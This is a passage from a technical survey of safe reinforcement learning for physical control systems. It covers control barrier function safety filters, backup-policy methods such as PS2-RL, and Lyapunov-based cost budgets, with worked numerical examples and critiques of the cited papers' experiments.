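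This part of the proof has two gaps. First, Hu and colleagues estimate the maximum curvature from samples, and the threshold is inversely proportional to that maximum. The proof for the levitating ball would fail if the true maximum were more than about 1.5 times the largest sampled value, while the Lorenz result would hold up to a factor of eight. Second, they sample only inside the small ball, but the bound must also hold somewhat beyond it. Computing interval bounds on the curvature over a slightly larger ball would close both gaps.

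### From the model to the machine

A verifier proves a statement about the equations that model a machine. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, for example, certify a pendulum model that advances in steps of 0.05 seconds and holds the speed and forces constant during each step. At 12 radians per second, the highest speed in the original box, the pendulum turns by 34 degrees in one step. Gravity's torque changes considerably over that angle, but in the model it stays constant until the next step. A certificate with a disturbance limit covers such differences between model and machine only if they stay within the limit.

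The guarantee also applies only to the finished controller. During training, the learner searches for states in which the current controller fails, so it has to work in simulation. Hu and colleagues need the physical system only to collect data before training, but in their examples they choose states and actions at random within fixed ranges, and they do not yet have a certificate to determine which of these experiments are safe. The 2017 method addresses this stage by certifying a region before each measurement.

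## Filters that correct each action

A verifier certifies a finished controller, but not the actions that a learner tries during training. A safety filter checks those actions one at a time and changes each only as much as a barrier condition requires. With a valid barrier function and a correct model, the system stays safe even if the learner proposes actions at random.

### The filter as a quadratic program

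Under control-affine dynamics, the rate of change of h is ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), where ∇h(x) lists the slopes of h along the state variables. If the learner proposes the action u_L, the filter solves

minimize |u − u_L|² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The state x is known when the filter runs, so the constraint is linear in u. This makes the problem a small quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. Actuator limits add further linear constraints.

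Suppose dx/dt = u, with a wall at x = 1, h = 1 − x and α(h) = 2h. Since dh/dt = −u, the constraint becomes u ≤ 2(1 − x). At x = 0.5 the limit is 1, so a proposed u = 1 passes unchanged. At x = 0.9 the limit is 0.2, and the filter reduces the same proposal to 0.2. If the learner keeps proposing 1, the distance to the wall shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t) from x = 0.5 onwards, and the system never reaches the wall.

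An unknown push d of up to 0.1 in either direction changes the dynamics to dx/dt = u + d. A robust filter covers the worst case by requiring u + 0.1 ≤ 2(1 − x), so at x = 0.9 it allows u to be at most 0.1. Without this margin, a constant push of 0.1 towards the wall would take the system to x = 1.05, where the largest permitted action, −0.1, cancels the push. When there is no push, the margin stops the system at x = 0.95, even though positions up to x = 1 are safe.

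Measurements can make the filter less restrictive. If a Gaussian process fitted to them predicts a push of 0.06 near x = 0.9, with an error bar of 0.01, the filter has to allow for a push of only 0.07, and the limit on u rises from 0.1 to 0.13.

### Actuator limits and sampling

In the wall example, the filter chooses the speed directly, but most machines have to brake. Suppose the action is an acceleration between −1 and 1, and the system is at x = 0.9, moving towards the wall at speed 0.5. Even at full braking, stopping takes a distance of 0.5²/2 = 0.125, and only 0.1 is left. The system will hit the wall even though h = 1 − x is still positive. This h gives no useful constraint on the action, because dh/dt = −v does not contain the action.

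A barrier function that respects the brakes subtracts the stopping distance. For motion towards the wall it is

h = 1 − x − v²/2.

At x = 0.9 and v = 0.5 this gives −0.025, so the state correctly counts as unsafe. The highest safe speed at x = 0.9 is about 0.447. The rate of change is dh/dt = −v(1 + u), which is zero under full braking, so every safe state has at least one permitted action that satisfies the condition.

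High-order barrier functions instead keep h = 1 − x and constrain its second derivative, where the acceleration appears. The designer then doesn't have to work out stopping distances. But the constraint may require more braking than the actuators can deliver, and then the quadratic program has no solution.

Digital controllers hold each action until the next sample, which can carry the system past the wall. With α(h) = 100h in the original wall example, the filter allows u = 10 at x = 0.9, and holding that action for 0.02 seconds takes the system to x = 1.1, beyond the wall at x = 1. With α(h) = 2h, the system would cross the wall only if the controller held an action for more than half a second. Late measurements are also dangerous. At x = 0.9 and speed 0.44, the braking system can stop within 0.097, but it covers another 0.009 during a delay of 0.02 seconds, and the wall is only 0.1 away.

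### A Gaussian process inside the filter

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combines a filter with a Gaussian process and an ordinary learning algorithm. The system evolves in discrete time as x′ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x), where f and g form a known, possibly poor model and d is the unknown error.

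Their barrier functions are linear, h(x) = p·x + q, so several of them together describe a safe set with flat sides. Linearity keeps the constraint linear in u, and it makes the effect of model error easy to bound. If the Gaussian process predicts d with mean μ and uncertainty σᵢ in coordinate i, errors of up to kσᵢ can lower h by at most k(|p₁|σ₁ + … + |pₙ|σₙ). The filter therefore requires

h(f(x) + g(x)u + μ(x)) − k(|p₁|σ₁ + … + |pₙ|σₙ) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) − ε.

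The slack variable ε ≥ 0 lets the program return an action even when the actuators are too weak to satisfy the barrier condition. A penalty weight of around 10¹² keeps ε at zero whenever possible.

If the slack ε is zero throughout the safe set, the theorem guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the system never leaves the set. Otherwise, let ε* be the largest value of ε in the safe set. The system then stays in the larger set h ≥ −ε*/γ, provided that ε does not exceed ε* anywhere in this larger set.

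That proviso fails for the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u, with forces between −0.4 and 0.4, if h = 3 − x and γ = 1. At x = 3, the strongest corrective force, −0.4, leads to 3.2, so the program needs a slack of 0.2 and the larger set ends at 3.2. At 3.2, the same force leads to 3.44, which needs a slack of 0.44. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the state grows without bound. Cheng and colleagues state that they assume a valid safe set and that finding one takes heavy computation.

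The filter also complicates learning. If the learner proposes driving into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, a standard update adjusts the policy around the proposed action rather than the one the car took. Cheng and colleagues add the filter's past corrections to the next proposal, so that learning continues from what the machine did. A neural network approximates the sum of these corrections, which avoids storing every old policy. Errors in this approximation can reduce performance but not safety, because the quadratic program still checks the final action.

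### Two simulated tests

The first task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, using a model that overestimated both its mass and its length by 40%. Cheng and colleagues combined the filter with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, and the pendulum stayed within the safe range throughout learning with both. Without the filter, both algorithms severely violated the limit. Early in training, the filter held the pendulum at the edge of the safe range. By the end, the learned policies' actions no longer needed correction.

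In the second task, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in a line, aiming to save fuel while keeping at least 2 metres from its neighbours. Its model ignored drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately. Learners with the filter never violated the distance constraint, whereas almost all trials without it included collisions, even late in training. DDPG never learned to drive well, with or without the filter, but it stayed safe with the filter. This supports the main argument for filters, that safety should not depend on whether learning succeeds.

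Neither test exactly meets the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires deterministic dynamics, but Cheng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every car's acceleration. In the pendulum task, the model's mass and length are wrong, so a given torque accelerates the pendulum about 2.7 times as much as the model predicts. The error term d(x) cannot represent this difference because it depends only on the state.

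Cheng and colleagues give k = 2 as an example of 95% confidence, but these error bars, like those in the 2017 experiment, lack the joint coverage that the theorem needs. The pendulum test also shows little about infeasible programs, because the motor is strong. At the edge of the safe range, gravity accelerates the pendulum by about 12 radians per second squared, while the motor can accelerate it by up to 45.

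### Correcting Lyapunov and barrier conditions together

A barrier condition keeps a walking robot's foot on safe ground, but it does not keep the robot walking. Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, put both requirements into one program:

minimize |u|² + ws² subject to dV/dt + cV ≤ s and the barrier conditions.

V is a Lyapunov function that measures the distance from a periodic walking motion, and w is a large weight. The slack s relaxes the Lyapunov condition but not the barrier conditions, so safety takes priority when the two conflict.

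In the wall example, a goal at x = 1.5 produces such a conflict. With V = (x − 1.5)² and c = 2, the Lyapunov condition at x = 0.9 requires u ≥ 0.6, but the barrier condition requires u ≤ 0.2. With a large w, the program returns u = 0.2.

The robot's planned step is 0.35 metres long, and the near edge of the next stepping stone lies at a random distance centred on 0.35 metres, so the planned step would fall short on about half of the stones.

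A filter that always gives safety priority can also stop a system permanently, which is called deadlock. If a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round pillar, the filter removes the part of the motion that points at the pillar. No motion remains, so the robot stops in front of the pillar even though a safe way round exists. Kushwaha and Biron list infeasible programs and deadlock as the main open problems for strict barrier filters. For combined methods, they list the main problem as whether both conditions can be met together under model error. A learner may escape a deadlock by proposing a sideways step, but the filter does not search for one.

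Choi and colleagues deal with model error by learning corrections to the conditions themselves. The true rate of change of V differs from the model's prediction by a term of the form b(x) + a(x)·u, and so does the relevant derivative of each barrier function. A neural network estimates a and b for each condition. The reward is higher when the corrected predictions match the rates measured from the robot's motion, and it includes a penalty for falls.

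These estimates have no error bars, so the filter treats them as exact. In the wall example, if the true push is 0.1 and the network has learned 0.05, the system settles at x = 1.025, just beyond the wall.

### Walking on stepping stones

Choi and colleagues used a simulation of RABBIT, a planar robot with two legs and five links. The simulated robot had twice the mass given in the model. Each stepping stone was 5 centimetres long. Two barrier functions guided the swinging foot, and further constraints prevented slipping. Training took 133 episodes of up to ten steps each.

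With the trained controller, the robot then walked across 20 random stones without missing one or exceeding the friction limit. With the same program but no learned corrections, it missed a stone after 5.6 steps on average over ten runs. Twenty successes in a row are modest evidence, because if the steps were independent, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% per step at 95% confidence.

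The corrections also worked for some changes the robot had not encountered in training. With the original link masses and an extra load on the torso, the robot stayed within all limits for loads between 43 and 72 kilograms, or 134% to 225% of its own weight. The 43-kilogram minimum suggests that the corrections help a heavy robot but not a lightly loaded one.

Whether learning succeeds depends on how long the uncorrected controller runs before failing. When the robot had 0.7 times the assumed mass, that controller failed after one step, and training still worked. At 0.5 times the assumed mass, it failed after 0.06 seconds, and training failed too. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that their program may have no solution, though they found this much rarer after training. Their method does not keep the robot safe during learning, because it only penalizes falls.

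*Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (2021) addresses the same problem, that barrier conditions need an accurate model and none is available for the hardware. It also reduces the resulting error by learning over repeated episodes, and it reports the first experiment with barrier functions on a physical bipedal robot.

### Building the safe set from a backup policy

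All the filters above need a barrier function that respects the actuator limits, and finding one is hard. A backup barrier function replaces this search with a simulation. The designer supplies a small base set, in which a simple controller can keep the system forever, and a backup policy that tries to bring the system there. A state counts as safe if the backup policy takes the system from that state to the base set within T seconds without breaking a limit.

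Let h_S describe the safety limits and h_B the base set. The backup barrier function at x is the smaller of two values, the lowest h_S along the simulated backup run and h_B at the end of that run. The resulting set is control-invariant because the backup policy keeps the system inside it.

In the braking example, suppose the backup policy is full braking and the base set is the states at rest. From x = 0.9 and speed 0.4, the simulated run ends at 0.98, so the state is safe. From speed 0.5, it would end at 1.025, which is past the limit, so that state is rejected. The simulation gives the same results as the stopping-distance rule, but nobody has to derive the rule. A backup policy that brakes at half strength would accept speeds only up to 0.316 instead of 0.447. A horizon of T = 0.3 seconds would also rule out the speed of 0.4, because stopping takes 0.4 seconds. A weak policy or a short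 horizon makes the safe set smaller, but the states that remain in it are still safe.

To filter an action, the program computes how a small change in the present state would shift each point of the backup run. Each point then gives one linear constraint on u. The action affects these constraints immediately, even when it has no immediate effect on h_S. For example, braking does not immediately change the position, but it does change the predicted stopping point. The program always has a solution when the state is in the safe set, because the backup policy's own action satisfies every constraint.

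A backup filter simulates one fixed policy with a model assumed to be exact, whereas SafeMPC optimizes a new return plan at every step and allows for model error.

### PS2-RL

Engineers usually design the backup policy by hand, which tends to give a small safe set. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train the policy instead. Their method, PS2-RL, has three parts.

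To build a small certified base set, the designer linearizes the system at an equilibrium, such as hover for a drone, and computes a linear controller with its quadratic Lyapunov function. Yun and colleagues prove that a small enough level set of this function lies within the safety limits, and that inside it the controller needs no more force than the actuators can supply and the function always decreases. For their drone, they checked the chosen level against the actuator limits and the ceiling. A verifier of the kind described earlier could also check that the function decreases under the full nonlinear dynamics.

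**A learned backup policy.** A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a neural network to reach the base set. A run has a value of βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps, with β slightly below 1, and zero if it breaks a limit first. Any safe arrival therefore has a higher value than a failure, and faster arrivals have higher values. With β = 0.99, arriving after 50 steps has a value of 0.61, and arriving after 100 steps has a value of 0.37. The network needs no certificate of its own because the simulated backup run checks its behaviour from each state.

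The backup policy now stays fixed, and a second policy learns the actual task. Its last layer is the quadratic program, which projects each proposed action onto the nearest one that satisfies the backup constraints. The layer is differentiable, so the training algorithm can compute how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. In the wall example at x = 0.9, the executed action stays at 0.2 when the proposal rises from 1 to 2, and an algorithm that ignores the filter would miss this. Yun and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough network, the projected policy can approximate any continuous policy that satisfies the constraints.

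### Results on a unicycle and a drone

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL in simulation on two tasks whose target paths leave the safe set by design. A unicycle model had to follow a wave that swings 2.5 metres to either side of a lane's centre while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. A drone with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres while staying below a 3-metre ceiling. They trained each method with 10 random seeds and ran 1,000 episodes per seed. The errors in the table are averages over the middle half of the seeds.

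| Method | Unicycle: safe episodes | Unicycle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Fixed barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
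| Low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Constrained learning, SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained learning, CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

PS2-RL had the lowest position error in both tasks among the methods that were always safe. Some of its error in the unicycle task was unavoidable, because the wave it had to follow leaves the safe lane. Even a policy that stayed on the wave inside the lane and on the lane's edge elsewhere would have an error of 0.35 metres.

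The full method outperformed the fixed barrier filter by a wide margin on the drone, partly because the fixed filter was a weak competitor. That filter needs an explicit barrier function, and Yun and colleagues considered it impractical to compute a verified one for ten state variables. They instead used a high-order barrier function, whose constraint contains the drone's thrust but not its rotation. The filter could therefore brake the climb only by changing the thrust, although tilting the drone is essential in this manoeuvre. The version with a hand-designed backup is a fairer comparison because it differs from the full method only in the backup policy. Training that policy instead of designing it by hand cut the drone's position error by 56%.

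The drone's backup policy also shows the source of this improvement. The learned policy recovered safely from 84% of the test states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the learned policy recovered from 69% and the hand-designed one from 36%.

Penalising violations heavily worked surprisingly well, although it gives no guarantee. It kept the unicycle safe in every episode and the drone safe in 99.9% of episodes. The drone's worst violation was 4 millimetres, and its error was lower than with the hand-designed backup. However, the failure rate is unknown until the tests are run. The two constrained-learning methods, which limit only the expected cost, were less consistent. In both tasks, each produced at least one policy that was unsafe in all 1,000 episodes.

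### What the projection contributes

After training, Yun and colleagues switched off the projection for the drone policy that tracked the loop best among the ten seeds. Safety fell from 100% to 0%, and the drone exceeded the ceiling by 0.49 metres on average, which is almost as high as the target loop. The network had learned to track the whole loop, and only the projection had kept the drone below the ceiling.

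In the pendulum test of Cheng and colleagues, the filter had become inactive by the end of training. The tasks probably explain the difference from the drone. The pendulum's reward favors staying upright, away from the limits, while the drone's reward favors flying through the ceiling. The filter can therefore be temporary for the pendulum, but the drone needs it whenever it operates.

In the reverse experiment, Yun and colleagues added the projection to a policy trained without it. This policy was safe in every episode, as expected from the theorem. Training with the projection is therefore not needed for safety, but it reduced the position error by a further 45%.

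### Computation and assumptions

The drone's program has four actions and 110 constraints, most of them from the 101 points of a two-second backup run. Each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor, well within the 20-millisecond control period. Adding two side walls raised the number of constraints to 312 and the decision time to 0.82 milliseconds, and all 10,000 episodes were again safe. Training took 40 minutes for the backup policy and almost 13 hours for the task policy.

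Yun and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to find the effects on the backup run grows with the cube of the number of state variables. Doubling that number multiplies this part of the computation by eight, far less than the exponential growth of a grid.

It is less clear how much of the theoretical safe set the learned policy covers when the system has many dimensions. For the unicycle, Yun and colleagues could compute the largest control-invariant set numerically, and a backup policy with a longer, three-second horizon covered 98% of it at 5 metres per second. The drone's state has ten dimensions, too many for this comparison or for uniform sampling, so they trained and tested its backup policy on states close to the loop. The policy may recover less often from states that do not occur in this task.

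The guarantee requires known, deterministic, control-affine dynamics and a start inside the certified set. Yun and colleagues used only starts inside this set, and their simulator used the same equations as the filter. The perfect safety record therefore mainly confirms that the theorem and the program work as intended, and it provides no evidence about wind gusts, sensor errors or an incorrect mass value in the model. The filter also checks the backup run only at discrete times, so safety between samples requires a fast enough control rate. At its starting speed of 4.5 metres per second, the drone moves 9 centimetres between samples.

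### Model knowledge and learning-time safety compared with 2017

The method of Cheng and colleagues is the closest to that of Berkenkamp et al. (2017). Both learn the error of a rough model and guarantee safety from the first trial, as long as the true error stays within the error bars. But the 2017 method enlarges its certified region as data arrive. Cheng and colleagues need a valid safe set from the outset and never enlarge it, so new data only relax the limits on actions inside it. Their filter avoids the grid test because it checks only the system's current state.

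The 2017 certificate also proves convergence to the goal, while a barrier filter may leave the system safe and stuck.

PS2-RL needs much more model knowledge than either. Its task policy is safe throughout training, including exploration, but its backup policy learns by breaking the limits, which is acceptable only in a simulator. A designer who has the exact dynamics could also train the task policy in a simulator, as Perkins and Barto observed about their own method. The practical value of PS2-RL therefore comes from its filter, which stays active after training.

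Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics to future work. To handle them, the simulated backup run would have to cover every plausible model, and over the drone's 100 steps the set of predicted states could grow far more than in SafeMPC's short plans.

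## Guarantees on expected cost

A designer with no model of the system and no known Lipschitz constants can still aim to keep expected cost within a budget, which is a weaker guarantee than the filters provide. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) derive this guarantee from what they call a Lyapunov function, although their function is unrelated to distance from a goal.

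### A bound on future cost

The constrained Markov decision process assigns each state x a constraint cost d(x) ≥ 0, for example 1 on an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. An episode starts at x₀ and runs until it reaches a terminal state. The policy should minimize a separate task cost, such as travel time, while keeping the expected sum of d over the episode at or below a budget d₀.

The function L(x) is an upper bound on the expected constraint cost still to come from x. It is zero at the terminal state, never negative, and satisfies two conditions:

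T_π,d[L](x) ≤ L(x) at every non-terminal state, and L(x₀) ≤ d₀.

The operator T_π,d looks one step ahead under the policy π. It adds the cost of the present state to the expected value of L at the next state x′:

T_π,d[L](x) = d(x) + E[L(x′)].

The first condition therefore requires L to fall, on average, by at least the cost just incurred. Applying it at each state in turn gives

L(x₀) ≥ d(x₀) + E[L(x₁)] ≥ d(x₀) + E[d(x₁)] + E[L(x₂)] ≥ …

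After n steps, L(x₀) is at least the expected cost so far plus E[L(xₙ)]. Since E[L(xₙ)] is never negative, the expected cost of the first n steps is at most L(x₀), which is at most d₀. This holds for every n, so the same bound applies to the whole episode.

The Lyapunov functions in earlier sections fall as the system approaches its goal. Here, L only has to fall on average, and it need not fall at all where d is zero, so a drone could circle indefinitely at constant L. The level sets of L do not confine the system. The budget also applies only to episodes that start at x₀, since L may be larger than d₀ elsewhere.

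### Spreading the unused budget

The construction starts from a baseline policy that already meets the budget. The baseline's own expected future cost, D(x), satisfies both conditions, but using it as L would forbid any change that raises the expected cost, even if much of the budget is unused. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance ε to the cost of each step. L(x) becomes the expected sum of d + ε from x onwards under the baseline. If ε is the same everywhere and the baseline's expected episode length is N, then L(x₀) = D(x₀) + εN, so the largest possible allowance is

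ε = (d₀ − D(x₀))/N.

With a baseline cost of 0.3, a budget of 0.5 and an expected length of 10 steps, ε is 0.2/10 = 0.02.

A new policy then satisfies the first condition if, at each state, it raises the expected L at the next state by at most ε compared with the baseline. Suppose the baseline takes a detour to states where L averages 0.3, while a shortcut leads to states where L averages 0.5. The new policy may take the shortcut 10% of the time, because this raises the average by 0.02.

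A policy that wastes a step in a harmless place uses that step's whole allowance, because each extra step before the end adds 0.02 to L under the baseline. The budget therefore still holds when the new policy's episodes are longer than the baseline's.

As an alternative to spreading the unused budget evenly, the 2018 paper gives a linear program that maximizes the sum of the allowances over all states. Its solution puts the whole unused budget on the state that the baseline visits least. If the unused budget is 0.2 and the baseline visits that state 0.01 times per episode on average, the allowance is 0.2/0.01 = 20 there and zero everywhere else. The policy therefore gains a lot of freedom, but only in a state it rarely reaches.

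Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable Lyapunov function L admits the best policy within the budget, provided that the baseline is close enough to that policy. With episodes of up to 200 steps, costs of at most 1 per step and an unused budget of 5, this condition requires the action probabilities of the two policies to differ by at most about 0.006 percentage points at every state. A baseline this close is already practically optimal, so the theorem gives little information about how much a poor baseline can improve.

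### Safe policy iteration

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It computes the allowance and L for the current policy.
2. It computes the current policy's expected task cost from every state.
3. At each state, it chooses the action probabilities with the lowest predicted task cost that satisfy the first condition. The result becomes the new baseline.

The current policy already satisfies the condition, so step 3 always has a solution and the task cost never rises. Every intermediate policy stays within the budget. The standard alternative, the Lagrangian method, adds λ times the constraint cost to the task cost and raises λ while the policy is over budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy may violate the constraint while λ is still adapting.

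Exact policy iteration requires a finite set of states and known transition probabilities. For larger problems, Chow and colleagues train neural networks to estimate the future constraint cost and the remaining episode length. They train another network to match the action probabilities from step 3.

### Grid-world tests

In the 2018 tests, a simulated vehicle tries to cross a 25 × 25 grid in as few moves as possible. In 5% of moves, it goes to a random neighbouring square. Each visit to an obstacle adds a cost of 1, and the usual budget is 5.

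With known transition probabilities, safe policy iteration stayed within budget and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 50%. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings, but exceeded the budget as the density grew. Two older conservative methods stayed safe but hardly improved on the initial policy. One of them splits the budget evenly over the maximum of 200 steps, so the expected obstacle cost of each move is at most 0.025. This rules out any move that is likely to cross an obstacle, although the budget allows five crossings.

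On a 60 × 60 grid, solving an exact linear program for the optimal policy took over 9,500 seconds. Safe policy iteration took 60 rounds of about 25 seconds each, or about 1,500 seconds in total.

In a second set of tests, the learners had no access to the transition probabilities and received as input either the vehicle's position or an image of the map. Once a Lyapunov-based learner had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian learner often obtained less reward and was more likely to violate the constraint, even after an extensive search for a good λ. The theorem requires a safe starting policy, but all learners started from a random one, so the theorem did not cover the first part of training.

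### Two projections for continuous actions

A motor can apply any force within a range, so the algorithm cannot list every possible action. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) adapt the method to such systems in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*. They discount future costs by a factor γ per step, which changes the allowance to (1 − γ)(d₀ − D(x₀)).

**Parameter projection** limits each change Δθ in the policy's parameters. It replaces the first condition with a linear approximation and averages this over sampled states, which gives

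D(x₀) + b·Δθ ≤ d₀,

where b is the estimated gradient of the expected constraint cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 method without a Lyapunov function, uses the same constraint, as Chow and colleagues point out. The averaging removes the state-by-state condition on which the proof rests. Safety now depends on how accurate the linear approximation is for each update.

**Action projection** keeps a condition at each state. It adds a final layer to the policy that moves a proposed action a to the nearest action satisfying

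g·(a − a_B) ≤ ε,

where a_B is the baseline's action and g is the gradient of the predicted future constraint cost with respect to the action. The solution is a − λg, where λ is the larger of 0 and (g·(a − a_B) − ε)/(g·g). With one action, a_B = 0, g = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the layer reduces a proposal of 1 to 0.2. The paper has a plus sign in front of λg, evidently a misprint, since that would move the action to 1.8.

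The calculation is the same as in a barrier filter, but the constraint comes from a network trained on sampled costs rather than from the equations of motion. The constraint is also linear, while the true cost may curve upwards. If the true increase in cost is 0.1a + 0.2a², the permitted action of 0.2 raises the cost by 0.028, which is 40% more than the allowance of 0.02.

### Simulated robots

Chow and colleagues tested both projections on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They combined each projection with DDPG, which can learn from old data, and with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's data.

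| Task | What costs 1 | Steps per episode | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | A step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | A step outside a strip 5 units wide | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Each bomb collected | 15 | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
| Ant-Gather | Each bomb collected | up to 500 | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

Over ten random seeds, the Lyapunov-based methods quickly brought the average cost below the limit. Unconstrained DDPG and PPO exceeded it, and the Lagrangian versions fluctuated around it. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and violated the constraint less. On Point-Circle with DDPG, the Lagrangian method got much more reward but exceeded the limit more often.

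These budgets are loose. The cheetah may exceed its speed limit in a quarter of all steps. Each Ant-Gather episode starts with eight bombs, so a budget of ten has no effect unless bombs reappear. Chow and colleagues also searched over many training settings for each algorithm and reported the best one. On a physical machine, the unsafe runs under the rejected settings would also count against safety.

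### Indoor navigation

The next task was to drive a wheeled robot to a goal 5 to 10 metres away that it could not see at the start. The constraint cost depended on collision speed, so the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal before its collisions used up the budget of 100.

In simulation, the Lyapunov-based methods succeeded more often than the unconstrained and Lagrangian ones, including on harder tasks in a larger building, with goals up to 15 metres away. However, every method, including both projections, ended training above the budget. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness in the task and an overly strict budget.

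They then ran the action-projection policy on a real Fetch robot in an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. The robot covered 500 metres in five repetitions of 12 tasks. It avoided furniture and people, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. It also wobbled in a way the simulated robot had not, probably because its wheels slipped.

The trial supports transfer from simulation to a real building, but it did not test safety during learning, because training had already finished. It also had no baseline, so it can't show that the Lyapunov constraint caused the careful driving. Even 60 independent runs without a collision would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as about 5%.

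### What the method can do without

The navigation policy receives 68 numbers at each step, 64 of them distances measured by a laser scanner. A grid with only ten points per axis would have 10⁶⁸ points. Chow and colleagues' method needs sampled transitions and costs, but not a grid or a formula for the dynamics.

They also need no goal state, which suits tasks such as running or collecting objects. A designer can define safety in terms of anything a sensor can count, such as impacts or seconds above a speed limit. Perkins and Barto had to design their Lyapunov function by hand, whereas L follows automatically from a baseline policy and a budget.

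The baseline policy is hard to obtain when the dynamics are unknown. Chow and colleagues suggest using the policy with the lowest constraint cost, but the learner would first have to find it by trial and error, which could involve unsafe actions.

### Rare severe failures

A budget of d₀ = 0.5 on expected total cost allows a policy that commits a minor violation of cost 1 in half of all runs, but also one that has a crash of cost 50 in 1% of runs. The budget still limits how often large totals occur, because the probability of a total cost of at least c is at most d₀/c, which is 1% for c = 50.

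Assigning a cost of 1 only to the first entry into a dangerous region gives a more direct limit, because the expected cost is then the probability of ever entering it. The 2018 paper does this by adding a state variable that records whether the system has already entered. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar cost in its baselines, with a budget that requires a 95% chance of reaching the goal. It distinguishes this requirement from a guarantee of reaching the goal almost surely.

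Very small probabilities are hard to enforce this way. To limit entries to one run in 1,000, the budget must be 0.001, which leaves an allowance of at most 0.0001 per step in a ten-step episode. A neural network's estimate of future cost can easily be wrong by more than that. Confirming the limit with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 test runs without an entry.

A constraint can also apply to the worst runs instead of the average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes replacing expected cost with conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of runs. For the worst 5%, this average is 1 for the policy with minor violations and 10 for the one with rare crashes. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a utility function to the cost and reports less expected cost above the budget than a version that ignores risk. Both still allow violations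 in individual runs.

### Errors in the learned function

The proof assumes that L satisfies the first condition exactly. If a network's errors let the right-hand side exceed L by up to η at each step, the same inequalities bound the expected cost by d₀ + ηN, where N is now the new policy's expected episode length. With d₀ = 0.5 and η = 0.02, the bound rises to 0.7 for ten steps and 4.5 for 200. Because η is unknown for a trained network, we can't use the bound to certify the policy.

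Errors in the baseline's estimated cost are also dangerous. If the true cost is 0.5 but the network estimates 0.3, the algorithm allocates 0.2 more budget than is available.

Chow and colleagues (2019) propose two remedies. The first is to train the learner with a budget somewhat below d₀. The second is to use the next updates only to reduce the constraint cost when a policy exceeds the budget. This takes effect only after the learner has produced an unsafe policy.

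Stronger guarantees during learning again require error bars. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a known safe policy and uses confidence bounds on the costs and transition probabilities. With high probability, every policy the learner runs during learning stays within the cost limit. If the constraint cost is unknown, the learner first runs the safe policy repeatedly until it has enough data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* also requires safety in every learning episode, but assumes known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost.

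### Successors

The clearest direct successor is *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021). It keeps the Lyapunov-based constraints but turns them into a penalty that discourages updates close to the limit. This "barrier" is part of the training objective, not a barrier function h on the state. The method had fewer violations than earlier safe learners, close to zero in most tasks, and was more robust to errors in the value estimates. The paper also tests a simple method that backtracks after a violation, to examine how much earlier algorithms relied on such recovery to stay near their budgets.

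More recent work often tries to meet the same cost budget without a Lyapunov function. *CSPO* (2026), for example, keeps the idea behind parameter projection by building on CPO's constraint, which requires the current cost plus the predicted change to stay within the budget.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) is closer to the original idea because it gives every state its own cost budget. It learns from recorded data and permits only actions whose estimated future cost is within the current state's budget. Its theorem again bounds the expected total cost. Subtracting each cost from the budget would not be enough in a random environment, because an unlucky step can lead to a state from which even the safest policy costs more than the remaining budget.

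## Certificates learned from samples

Cost-budget methods need no equations of motion, but they don't show that a system returns to its goal. Other methods use the same kind of data to aim for stability or strict safety. Without a given model or a verifier, they train a neural network on observed transitions to act as a Lyapunov or barrier function and use it to guide the policy.

### One average instead of infinitely many conditions

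*Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC). An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the long-run consequences of the actor's actions. In LAC, the critic is also the candidate Lyapunov function v.

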